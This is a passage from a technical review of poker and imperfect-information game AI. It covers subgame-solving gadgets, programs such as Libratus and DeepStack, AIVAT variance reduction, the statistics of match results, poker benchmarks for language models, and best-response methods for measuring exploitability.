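| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
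| Resolving gadget | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin gadget | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Resolving gadget with estimates | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| Estimates, gifts and an allowance for errors | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

Across three games with three blueprints each, unsafe solving beat the plain resolving gadget in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, it made that game's best blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. In full-sized no-limit hold'em, a designer could not directly tell which of these cases applied.

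### Gadget games with several solutions

A gadget game can have many equilibria, some better than others in the full game. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example in which player 1 gets 1 for matching the opponent's coin and 0 for missing, but can also forfeit and lose 1. The blueprint forfeits half the time and chooses Heads otherwise, so it earns 0 if the opponent chose Heads and −1/2 if the opponent chose Tails. Any strategy that earns at least this much in both cases solves the resolving gadget, because the opponent then never gains by entering the subgame. These solutions include both the blueprint, which has an exploitability of 1, and an even mix of Heads and Tails, which has an exploitability of 0.

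The max-margin gadget's only solution here is to play Heads three-quarters of the time and Tails one-quarter. This improves both cases by 3/4 but leaves an exploitability of 1/4. Max-margin is therefore not always the better gadget, contrary to common belief.

Kubíček and colleagues recommend making the opponent enter the subgame from every private state with at least a tiny probability. Player 1 then has a reason to play well after every entry, so forfeiting is no longer part of any solution. They set these probabilities in proportion to how often the blueprint opponent would reach each state. The method therefore uses the same information as unsafe solving, but its safety does not depend on that information.

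In tests on Leduc, Liar's Dice and five-card Goofspiel, the method sometimes cut exploitability by more than half compared with ordinary gadget solutions. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but got worse as the blueprints improved. The resolving gadget with the new rule performed about as well as unsafe solving while keeping its guarantee.

### Libratus, DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games

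Libratus used subgame solving partly to deal with unexpected bets. A blueprint for no-limit poker can include only a few bet sizes, and earlier programs rounded any other bet to the nearest of these. Brown and Sandholm compared the two approaches in a game where the opponent could bet three-quarters of the pot but the blueprint covered only half-pot and full-pot bets. A program that rounded the bets was exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Their best method, which solved a new subgame each time the missing bet occurred, reduced this to 119. Libratus began solving subgames in the third betting round and solved a new one after every later bet by its opponent. In January 2017, it beat four leading professionals by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands.

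DeepStack searches from the first decision and never stores a complete strategy. Its approach goes back to CFR-D, an algorithm that Burch and colleagues introduced along with the gadget. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), CFR-D keeps a strategy only for the early part of the game and re-solves the rest when needed, which saves memory but takes more time. Burch and colleagues calculated that a computer could solve two-player limit hold'em this way with less than 16 gigabytes of memory, whereas a complete strategy would take over 200 terabytes, though the computation would still have taken too long.

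DeepStack keeps the probability of each hand it could hold and the counterfactual value of each hand the opponent could hold from each solution, which are what it needs to build the next gadget. Moravčík and colleagues proved that DeepStack's exploitability is at most *k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*, where ε is the largest error in its value network, *T* is the number of CFR iterations per search, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants for the game. More iterations reduce only the second term. Student of Games also solves again at every decision, and it too provably approaches perfect play as computation and network accuracy increase.

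ReBeL stops CFR at a random iteration instead of using a gadget, and it bases both its beliefs and its play on that iteration's strategies. The seven CFR iterations on the penny game, shown earlier, illustrate why this can work. Player 2 chose Heads with probability 1/2 on the first iteration, 1 on the next five and 1/5 on the last. Player 1's best reply to a belief taken from any one of these is always Heads or always Tails, and either is exploitable for 2/3. The reply is Heads for five of the seven iterations, so if player 1 picks an iteration at random, an opponent who doesn't know which one faces a strategy that chooses Heads with probability 5/7 and is exploitable for only 0.095. Brown and colleagues proved that ReBeL's play, averaged over the random choice of iteration, approximates an equilibrium, again with an error that depends on its value network.

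### Taking a single step

All four programs track every private state either player could be in, which is impractical in Stratego. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) proposes an alternative, which Ataraxos uses. At each decision, the program samples possible hidden states and plays the game out from them to estimate the value of each action. It then applies one update of a training algorithm to its action probabilities. If it does this at every decision, it plays as though training had continued for one more update across the whole game.

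A single small update can still move a strategy in the wrong direction, but only slightly. For example, player 1 in the penny game might start from the 50:50 blueprint and wrongly believe that player 2 also chooses Heads half the time. Tails then appears to earn 1 and Heads 1/2. Fully solving this subgame leads player 1 to choose Tails every time, which is exploitable for 2/3. One multiplicative-weights update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the probability of Heads only to 0.488, and exploitability rises from 0.167 to 0.179.

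In tests, the framework reduced approximate exploitability in abrupt Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, and outperformed belief-based search in the cooperative game Hanabi. The disadvantage of a single update is that extra computing time can make the estimates more accurate but can't move the strategy any further from the blueprint.

### Searching with a learned model

Search normally requires the rules of the game to work out what each action leads to. Kubíček and Lisý had their program learn the rules from complete games of self-play. One network converts each player's information into a compact description. A second predicts how both players' descriptions change after their moves, along with any reward and whether the game has ended. A third predicts which moves are legal. During play, the program uses these predictions to build a small game tree, adds a resolving gadget and solves the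 resulting game with CFR+.

In small versions of Goofspiel and of Oshi-Zumo, another bidding game, this search produced less exploitable strategies than R-NaD training alone, provided the model had enough groups for the private states. Exploitability in five-card Goofspiel stayed above zero even with a separate group for every private state, mainly because the model predicted rewards imperfectly. The program's 80% win rate came from fifteen-card Goofspiel. With fewer cards or a different way of grouping the private states, it won 54% to 62% of its matches against R-NaD.

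The gadget's guarantee applies to the game the model describes, which may differ from the real one. Grouping private states can also discard information the program had earlier. CFR's convergence proof still holds for Goofspiel when this happens, but not for Battleship or Stratego. The model also leaves out chance events, so it isn't suitable for poker.

### Continuing to train during play

In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek and colleagues continued policy-gradient training for several seconds at each decision. They tried this with unsafe solving and with the resolving gadget.

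The program implements the gadget without building the subgame explicitly, since the subgame may be far too large. A separate network generates possible hidden states. A small temporary network makes the opponent's extra decision, whether to enter the subgame or take the fixed payoff. After each simulated game, the program compares the value of entering with its estimate of the blueprint's value and updates the temporary network. It also updates the main strategy, in proportion to the probability that the opponent would have entered.

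Their second form of protection is to use the blueprint as a magnet that stays fixed. Let *e* be the blueprint's NashConv, *R* the largest reward in absolute value, and η the strength of the pull (written α in the section on self-play). If training reaches the equilibrium of the game with this pull, then:

NashConv of the new strategies ≤ *e* + *R* × √(4*e* / η)

The proof uses the fact that the two players together can gain at most *e* by leaving the blueprint, while each unit of KL divergence from it incurs a penalty of η. Their combined divergence is therefore at most *e*/η. A standard inequality converts this into a limit on how much the action probabilities can change, and multiplying that limit by *R* bounds the change in payoffs.

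With *R* = 1 and η = 0.2, the strength used in the experiments, the theorem allows a blueprint's NashConv to rise from 0.01 to as much as 0.46, or from 0.0001 to as much as 0.045. A nearly perfect blueprint therefore can't become highly exploitable, but the theorem allows it to become hundreds of times more exploitable than it was.

The bound also has conditions that actual play doesn't meet. It applies to two-player zero-sum games with strategies expressed in sequence form or as probabilities over complete plans, but the network outputs separate probabilities at each decision. The bound also assumes that the program solves the whole game. When the program uses the fixed magnet in a subgame with a fixed belief, the bound limits exploitability only within that subgame, and exploitability in the full game can be higher.

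### What extra training achieved

Kubicek and colleagues first tested blueprints close to equilibrium in the penny game and rock-paper-scissors. With unsafe solving and a fixed magnet, the strategy stayed close to the blueprint. When the magnet moved, as it does in normal R-NaD training, the strategy drifted toward a best response to the assumed opponent and became highly exploitable. The gadget made exploitability rise at first, while the temporary network was learning, and then kept it low.

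They next measured exploitability in Leduc, five-card Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship, using blueprints from early, middle and late in training. Every method substantially improved the most exploitable blueprints, the resolving gadget most of all. With the strongest blueprints in Leduc and Goofspiel, the gadget slightly increased exploitability, even when it had more time. The researchers suggest two causes, which the experiments did not separate. Training may not have converged in the early subgames, so errors accumulated in later ones. The sampled games, the generated hidden states and the estimates of the fixed payoffs were also noisy.

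For larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, the evidence is limited to match results. The searching programs played against a blueprint from a different training run, which used the same amount of time per decision to continue its ordinary training. They won more than 80% of their games in Battleship. All the methods that trained for longer did better than the single-update method. Unsafe solving often beat the gadget, though these results don't show that it was less exploitable.

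### Why updates leak into other positions

A neural network uses the same weights for every position, so training it on one position also changes its play in others. Suppose a simple network scores a bet as *w*₁ + *w*₂ in one position and as *w*₁ alone in another. A training step on the first position that raises both weights by 0.1 raises the first score by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, although the program has learned nothing new about the second position.

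During normal training, the program revisits all kinds of positions and can correct such side effects. During play, it trains only on the current subgame, so errors elsewhere accumulate. Kubicek and colleagues found in early experiments that this made the overall strategy worse. Within a game, their program must carry its updated weights from one decision to the next, because the gadget's guarantee depends on each search being consistent with the previous ones. After each game, it restores the blueprint's weights, losing whatever it learned.

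## What can match results tell about a strategy?

A match between two fixed strategies, A and B, estimates how much A wins from B per game on average when the players alternate seats. In poker, the luck of the cards can leave this estimate inaccurate after a very large number of games. Even a perfect estimate describes only how A does against B.

### How many hands a match needs

If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of σ, the average over *n* hands has a standard error of σ/√*n*. In about 95% of matches, the measured average is within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. To shrink this margin to the size of an edge *d*, a match needs:

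*n* = (1.96 × σ / *d*)²

Suppose σ is 10 big blinds and A's true edge is 0.05 big blinds per hand, which is about the win rate that *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) gives for strong professionals. The formula gives 392², or about 154,000 hands. About half of all matches this long would still fail to show that A is better, because the measured edge is as likely to be below 0.05 as above it. An 80% chance of a significant result requires about 314,000 hands.

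The real standard deviation can be higher than 10 big blinds per hand. In *AIVAT* (2016), Burch, Schmid and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 13 when a weak no-limit program played against itself. DeepStack beat a group of professionals by 0.492 big blinds per hand over 44,852 hands. Moravčík and colleagues reported that this result was just over four standard errors from zero, which implies a standard deviation of more than 20.

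An earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that a huge loss, but according to Burch and colleagues, the result was on the edge of statistical significance. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the 95% margin of error for a match of that length is 9 big blinds per hundred hands.

### How AIVAT removes luck

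Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool", to get more information from each hand. The evaluator has to know the strategy of at least one player, usually the computer program, and the opponent's private cards once the hand is over. The evaluator also needs a value function, which guesses how much each position is worth. The estimate for one hand has three parts:

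- **The base value.** The evaluator replaces the actual payoff with an average over every private hand the known player could have held. The weights are the probabilities that the known player would have held each hand and bet the same way. The opponent could not see these cards and would have acted identically against all of them.
- **A correction for each chance event.** This is the average guess before a card appears minus the guess after it. It subtracts something for a lucky card and adds something for an unlucky one.
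- **A correction for each choice by the known player.** A player who mixes between actions is in effect also rolling dice, so the evaluator makes the same subtraction using the strategy's own probabilities.

The estimate has no correction for the opponent's choices, because the evaluator doesn't know their probabilities.

Suppose the known player is first in Kuhn poker and follows the equilibrium that bets every King and a third of the Jacks. In one hand, this player bets a Jack, the opponent calls with a Queen, and the player loses 2. If the value function is exact for an equilibrium opponent, the calculation is:

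| Part | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 1/4 × (−2) + 3/4 × 2 | 1 |
| Correction for the decision to bet | 1/3 − 1 | −2/3 |
| Correction for the opponent's Queen | −1/18 − 1/3 | −7/18 |
| Estimate | | −1/18 |

The base value is positive because the bet would have come from a King three times as often as from a Jack. When the opponent holds the Queen, the position is worth 1/3 to the first player before the decision to bet and 1 after it. The final estimate exactly equals the value of the game.

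Every other hand between these two players also gives −1/18, so one hand would be enough. The opponent's choices add no noise, because an equilibrium opponent mixes only between actions that have the same expected value against an equilibrium strategy. This probably explains a result in Leduc poker that surprised Burch and colleagues. When an equilibrium strategy played itself, knowing only one player's strategy reduced the standard deviation from 3.51 chips to 0.006.

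As with the baselines used in training, a poor value function makes the estimate noisier but leaves the average correct. If the guess for the opponent's Queen were 1 instead of 1/3, the average guess before the deal would rise to 1/6. The correction would then be −5/6 when the opponent holds the Queen or Jack and 5/3 when they hold the King. The three corrections still average zero because the evaluator weights the guesses by the true probabilities of the cards. Burch and colleagues proved that this holds for any fixed value function, so a player can't raise their expected score by adapting to the evaluation method. In Leduc, the reduction in standard deviation fell from 99.8% to 75% when the opponent called or raised at random but the value function still assumed equilibrium play.

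The next table gives their measurements for no-limit hold'em, converted to big blinds, with the number of hands each method would need to detect an edge of 0.05. MIVAT, an older method, corrects only for chance events.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 10.6 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT with averaging over private hands | 8.0 | 99,000 |
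| AIVAT | 4.0 | 25,000 |

AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by just over 68%, even though the value function came from a very simplified version of the game. In the earlier example, the same reduction would lower the standard deviation from 10 to 3.1 and the number of hands needed from 154,000 to about 15,000.

DeepStack's value network provided better guesses and reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which would lower the number of hands required to about 3,500. Measured with AIVAT, DeepStack won an average of 486 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the professionals, more than 20 standard errors from zero. Moravčík and colleagues could also judge the players individually. Eleven of them finished 3,000 hands each, and DeepStack beat ten by a statistically significant margin. Counting chips alone would have left a margin of error of about 750 thousandths for each player, larger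 than DeepStack's average win.

### How an evaluator can get a false result

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the value function doesn't depend on the hands it corrects. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, violated this assumption using 10,000 published hands between Pluribus and human professionals. When they chose the value function that minimised the variance on those hands, all the players appeared to win about 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. By choosing other value functions, they could make Pluribus appear to lose by 95 standard errors or win by 93 on the same hands.

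Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus evaluation was correct. Pluribus lost chips overall in that match, but AIVAT showed that it was the better player. A reader who sees only the AIVAT-corrected result has to trust that the researchers fixed the value function in advance.

Stopping a match when the result looks favourable can also produce a false result. The usual 95% interval assumes that the number of hands was fixed beforehand. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated a leaderboard that checked the interval continuously and stopped as soon as it favoured the new entrant. When the entrant had no real advantage, the leaderboard still declared an advantage 61% of the time. *AV-AIVAT* instead combines AIVAT with confidence sequences, which are wider intervals designed to hold simultaneously at every point in the match. It also lets the value function learn from earlier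 hands, but never from the hand it is correcting.

They tested this on 71,439 no-limit hands played by 15 language-model agents. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. With AIVAT, the typical agent needed 57 hands for a margin of half a big blind per hand. No agent reached that margin by counting chips, even after 4,000 to 5,000 hands. However, the confidence sequences used for this comparison are valid only in the limit of long matches, and with AIVAT they gave false positives in 12% of tests instead of the intended 5%, so a verdict after a few dozen hands deserves some caution.

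### Why a winner can still be a weak player

No amount of extra play removes the dependence on the opponent. Results are intransitive when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Three Kuhn poker players can form such a cycle, if each follows an equilibrium except for these habits:

- The bluffer opens with a bet on every King and every Jack.
- The cautious player opens with a bet on every King but no Jacks, and folds every Queen to a bet.
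- The caller never opens with a bet, and calls every bet with the Queen.

The table shows the average winnings per hand of the player in each row, in antes, when the players alternate seats.

| | Bluffer | Cautious player | Caller | Equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | 0 | 1/18 | −1/9 | 0 |
| Cautious player | −1/18 | 0 | 1/18 | 0 |
| Caller | 1/9 | −1/18 | 0 | 0 |

If these three players meet in a tournament, the caller finishes first and the bluffer last. If another two cautious players enter, the order reverses. Timbers and colleagues warn that rankings can depend on the population of players in this way. The Elo system, which chess uses, gives each player a single rating, so it can't represent a cycle.

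All three break even against the equilibrium player no matter how long the match is, like the player in the first section who always folds the Queen.

The A2C agent that Timbers and colleagues trained on Leduc makes mistakes that a near-equilibrium opponent profits from, but the match result understates how much an opponent could gain from them. The agent lost 0.72 chips per game to a strategy computed with CFR+, about 30% of the 2.39 that a best response would win.

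The 30% is a rough estimate. The match lasted 1,024 games, and Timbers and colleagues gave no error margin. The standard deviations that Burch and colleagues measured in Leduc, 3.5 to 5.8 chips, imply a margin of 0.2 to 0.35 chips, so the true share could be from about 15% to 45%. In Liar's Dice, the same kind of agent lost 0.655 per game to CFR+, while a best response would have won 0.79, so the match revealed about 83% of the weakness. An evaluator who has only the match result can't tell how much of the weakness it revealed.

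### Language models at the poker table

Researchers began testing general-purpose language models on poker because the game requires reasoning about hidden information. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues) avoids the luck of the cards by asking models for decisions in 11,000 situations that a solver has already analysed. Provost and colleagues object that these hand-picked situations don't cover everything that arises in real play.

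Their own benchmark has models play full hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates an equilibrium. The program had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands. Each model played 5,000 hands, scored with AIVAT. The table shows some of the results from March 2026 in the same unit.

| Player | Chips won | AIVAT score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
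| GPT-5.3 (extra-high reasoning) | −26.3 | −16.0 | ±6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning) | 29.1 | −17.8 | ±7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9 | −20.4 | ±8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | ±4.5 |
| Grok 4 | −85.7 | −60.0 | ±15.1 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | ±3.4 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | ±25.6 |

The margins come from the standard deviations in the detailed results. The paper's main table uses margins of one standard deviation for the GPT-5 models and 1.96 for the others, which makes the GPT-5 scores look more precise than they are. With consistent margins, the first three models are too close to rank.

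GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 won chips from GTO Wizard AI, an opponent that was almost certainly better than they were. For GPT-5.4, the base value was 5.5 big blinds per hundred hands, from which AIVAT subtracted 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for choices by GTO Wizard AI that happened to help the model. GTO Wizard AI's strategy is the known one in these matches, since nobody has a table of a language model's action probabilities. Determining which player was better by counting chips would have been expensive. The 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915, so 154,000 would cost about $59,000.

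Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure exploitability. It detects actions that lose money against a near-perfect opponent, but not when a model plays an equilibrium action too often or too rarely, as the three Kuhn players do. They suspect that the language models are highly exploitable because the models tend to play each hand the same way every time. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold whenever it did.

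Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, used the same opponent to test whether written advice helps. Their software gives the model a description of the current situation and the relevant rules from a library that expert players wrote. The losses below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
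| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |

In Provost and colleagues' results, the margin of 44 for Claude Opus 4.6 is one standard error. If the other margins are also one standard error, the improvement is more than two standard errors for the first two models but only 1.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. Because Slumbot lost 194 to the same opponent, the researchers also conclude that their agents outperform Slumbot. But results can be intransitive, so this comparison doesn't establish that the agents would beat Slumbot in a direct match or are less exploitable.

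Public tournaments between models are harder to interpret. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* reports that nine models played 3,799 hands over five days at PokerBattle.ai in 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that o3 won, finishing $36,691 ahead with a big blind of $20, and attributes the win to consistent play. If the standard deviation was 10 big blinds per hand, this profit is about three standard errors. If it was over 20, as in DeepStack's match, the profit is less than one and a half standard errors, and the luckiest of nine equally good players would finish about one and a half ahead on average.

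Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table. The models can see how the others behaved in earlier hands and adapt. This makes the test more realistic, but because the strategies aren't fixed, the sample-size formula above doesn't strictly apply.

A poker ladder from the company Softmax reduces luck by playing every deal twice with the seats rotated, so that both sides benefit from good cards. It includes no-limit hold'em and two small games, Kuhn and Leduc poker, for which it calculates exact exploitability. A model faces only twelve distinct decisions in Kuhn poker, so an evaluator can ask for each one many times and estimate the whole strategy. Low exploitability in Kuhn poker would still be weak evidence about the model's exploitability in hold'em.

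### Werewolf and other hidden-role games

In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion and votes. Each game ends in only a win or a loss, so a few games give little information. The Decoder describes a test by Foaster.ai with two werewolves and four villagers, in which each pair of models played ten games per role. GPT-5 ranked first by Elo and won 96.7% of its games. Its overall lead is probably real, but the results for individual pairings are uncertain. A model that wins all ten games against an opponent could still have a true win rate as low as 69%.

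Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf and two-player no-limit hold'em to their Game Arena in February 2026. The announcement, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf. It gives no match counts, error margins or exploitability figures for either game, and refers readers to Kaggle for the methods.

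Exploitability would also be less informative in Werewolf because equilibrium strategies lose their guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games, as *Reevaluating Openended Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes. A villager's result depends on teammates as well as opponents, so a model can look strong because its teammates are good at spotting lies.

A model can also win because its opponent times out or repeatedly makes invalid moves. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses one part of its statistical model for games that end early in this way and another for games that finish normally. Its data cover about 38,000 matches in 30 games among 57 models and some human players. That averages less than one match per game for each pair of models, so the framework has to assume that a few underlying skills explain results across different games and opponents.

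## How are weaknesses found in games too large to solve?

To find out how a strategy would do against its worst-case opponent, researchers must calculate a best response or build an opponent that approximates one. The exact calculation takes under a minute in the mid-sized games used to compare training methods, and researchers have also done it for a full-sized poker game, two-player limit Texas hold'em.

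### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

Limit hold'em is so large that a program examining three billion game states per second would need about ten years to visit each one once. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the calculation to 76 days of processor time with four changes:

- **Follow the public part of the game.** A player can hold up to 1,326 different hands after the same bets and shared cards. The usual method looks up the opponent's strategy again for each of these hands, although the opponent can't see them and acts the same way against all of them. The faster method looks it up once and reuses the answer, which made the calculation roughly 110 times faster.
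- **Sort the hands at the showdown.** Instead of comparing every hand with every opposing hand, the program ranks them by strength and moves up the list, keeping a running total of the probability that the opponent holds something weaker. It then corrects for hands that share a card. This was 7.7 times faster.
- **Treat equivalent suits as one.** This shrinks the tree by a factor of 21.5, provided that the strategy also treats those suits alike.
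- **Divide the work.** The game splits into 24,570 parts that take about 4.5 minutes each, so 72 processors can finish in just over a day.

Because none of these changes is an approximation, the researchers could calculate the exact exploitability of programs that had entered the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives some of the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Rockhopper had won the competition's main event.

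| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

The winner was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean, which it had barely beaten. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9 but would have lost 399 to a best response. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional hopes to win about 50. Johanson and colleagues note that an opponent who didn't know a program's complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win as much as a best response.

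Most of these programs had solved a simplified game, or abstraction, that treats similar hands as identical. Earlier research on toy poker games had found that a finer grouping of hands could make the resulting strategy much more exploitable. In limit hold'em, however, larger abstractions consistently lowered exploitability under all four grouping methods tested.

However, solving an abstraction more accurately did not always help. As the solver ran longer, its strategy kept improving within the simplified game, but its exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose. The researchers compare this to overfitting, in which a model improves on its training data while getting worse on new data. They also found that making the simplified game's payoffs less accurate could help slightly. Adding 7% to the winner's payoff lowered the resulting strategy's exploitability in the real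 game from 267 to 261, possibly because the bonus hides some of the errors caused by grouping hands.

### Cepheus

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe Cepheus, a program they first announced in 2015 that is exploitable for 0.000986 big blinds per game. They computed its strategy with CFR+ and grouped hands only if they differed just by equivalent suits. This took 200 machines 68.5 days and used 900 years of processor time. Compression reduced the storage from 262 terabytes to 11.

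CFR's theoretical guarantee applies to the average strategy, but the researchers used the latest strategy for Cepheus because they measured exploitability and found that the average was more exploitable. In a game where they could not calculate exploitability, they would have had no direct way to tell which strategy was less exploitable.

They call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell Cepheus from a perfect player. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, the threshold is:

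1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds per hand

Below this threshold, even a worst-case opponent would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of being behind after all those hands.

Cepheus also made it possible to compare two ways of testing older programs. The table shows how much each program loses to a best response and to Cepheus, again in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The margins of error for the matches against Cepheus are 2 to 3.

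| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Cepheus, a nearly perfect opponent, won between 4% and 25% of what a best response would have won. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than its predecessors did, yet it was the most exploitable program in the table. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed a finer grouping of hands but gave no guarantee about the strategy as a whole.

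### Local best response

No-limit hold'em is far too large for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR), which plays hands against a program and looks only one action ahead. LBR needs to know the probability of each of the program's actions with every hand it could hold. At each decision, LBR takes three steps:

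1. It uses the program's strategy and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hand the program could have.
2. It estimates the value of each action, assuming that the program may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody bets again before the showdown.
3. It chooses the action with the highest value, or folds if no action is worth more than zero.

Folding counts as zero, so the chips already in the pot are there to be won. The estimates for the other actions are:

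call = *w* × *pot* − (1 − *w*) × *cost*

bet = *f* × *pot* + (1 − *f*) × [*w*′ × (*pot* + *b*) − (1 − *w*′) × (*cost* + *b*)]

Here *w* is the probability of winning a showdown, *cost* is the number of chips needed to call, *b* is the size of the bet or raise, *f* is the probability that the program folds to it, and *w*′ is the probability of winning against the hands that don't fold.

The second player in Kuhn poker who always folds the Queen to a bet shows what this method can find and what it can miss. The pot starts at 2, and the second player otherwise follows the equilibrium. LBR moves first and makes these estimates:

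| LBR's card | Pass | Bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 0 | 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | bet |
| Queen | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | pass |
| King | 2 | 2 | tie |

LBR exploits the main weakness by betting every Jack. With the King, passing is better because the opponent would sometimes bluff with a Jack after a pass. But LBR assumes there will be no more betting, so its estimates for betting and passing are equal. If it breaks the tie by betting, it wins 1/18 of an ante per hand. That is 1/9 above the value of the game, while the true exploitability is 1/6.

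LBR can underestimate exploitability in this way, but it can overestimate it only through sampling error, because LBR is a legal strategy and no legal strategy can earn more than a best response.

### What LBR found in no-limit programs

Lisý and Bowling tested several programs from the annual competition and another program that did not group hands but used only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. The table shows LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the rows marked "late rounds", LBR only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds. The 95% confidence margins range from 37 to 152.

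| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No hand grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, pot or all-in, late rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, late rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Each of the competition programs would lose more than 3,000 to its worst-case opponent, at least four times as much as it would lose by folding every hand. Yet every match between the top three programs of 2016 ended with a margin below 24. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition, but LBR won less against Act1 than against Slumbot. This doesn't prove that Act1 is less exploitable, because LBR's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability.

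Most of these losses came from grouping hands. The programs lost heavily even when LBR made only pot-sized or all-in bets, so that they rarely if ever faced a bet size their strategies did not cover. The program without hand grouping was instead vulnerable to unfamiliar bet sizes, which LBR could exploit because the program had to treat each one as one of the few sizes its strategy covered. Libratus later addressed this problem by solving a new subgame after an unexpected bet.

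LBR often does worse when it has more options, which can never happen with a true best response. It won 4,675 from Hyperborean when it waited until the third round to bet, but only 574 when it could bet from the start. LBR bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, before it has learned much about the opponent's hand. Moravčík and colleagues note that waiting also lets the pot grow, which makes the opponent's later mistakes more expensive.

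The effect is clearest against a player who always calls. With 200 big blinds each, the best response is to wait for all the shared cards and then bet everything with any hand that is more likely to win than lose. This earns about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR earned 34 when it could bet at any time and 49 when it had to wait until the third round.

### Approximate best response

When one player's strategy is fixed, that player's moves can be treated as chance events with known probabilities. The other player then faces a single-agent problem and, unlike in self-play, does not have to adapt to a changing opponent. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit hold'em, therefore uses ordinary deep reinforcement learning to train an opponent against the program under test.

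Timbers and colleagues added search to this idea and called the result approximate best response (ABR). At each decision, ABR does the following:

1. It calculates the exact probability of every hidden state from the fixed player's strategy and the moves so far.
2. It draws a hidden state with these probabilities and simulates play from there, using a neural network to estimate values where the simulation stops.
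3. It repeats this, 800 times per decision in the card and dice games, and chooses an action based on how often the simulations tried each one.

After each game, ABR trains the network to predict the search's choices and the final result. ABR's search avoids both errors of perfect information Monte Carlo search. It stores its statistics by information set, which prevents strategy fusion, and it gets the correct probabilities for the hidden cards from the known, fixed strategy.

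In small games, the researchers could check how much of the true NashConv a network-based ABR found:

| Game | Strategy under test | NashConv | Found by ABR | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | Uniformly random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc | A2C agent | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Uniformly random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
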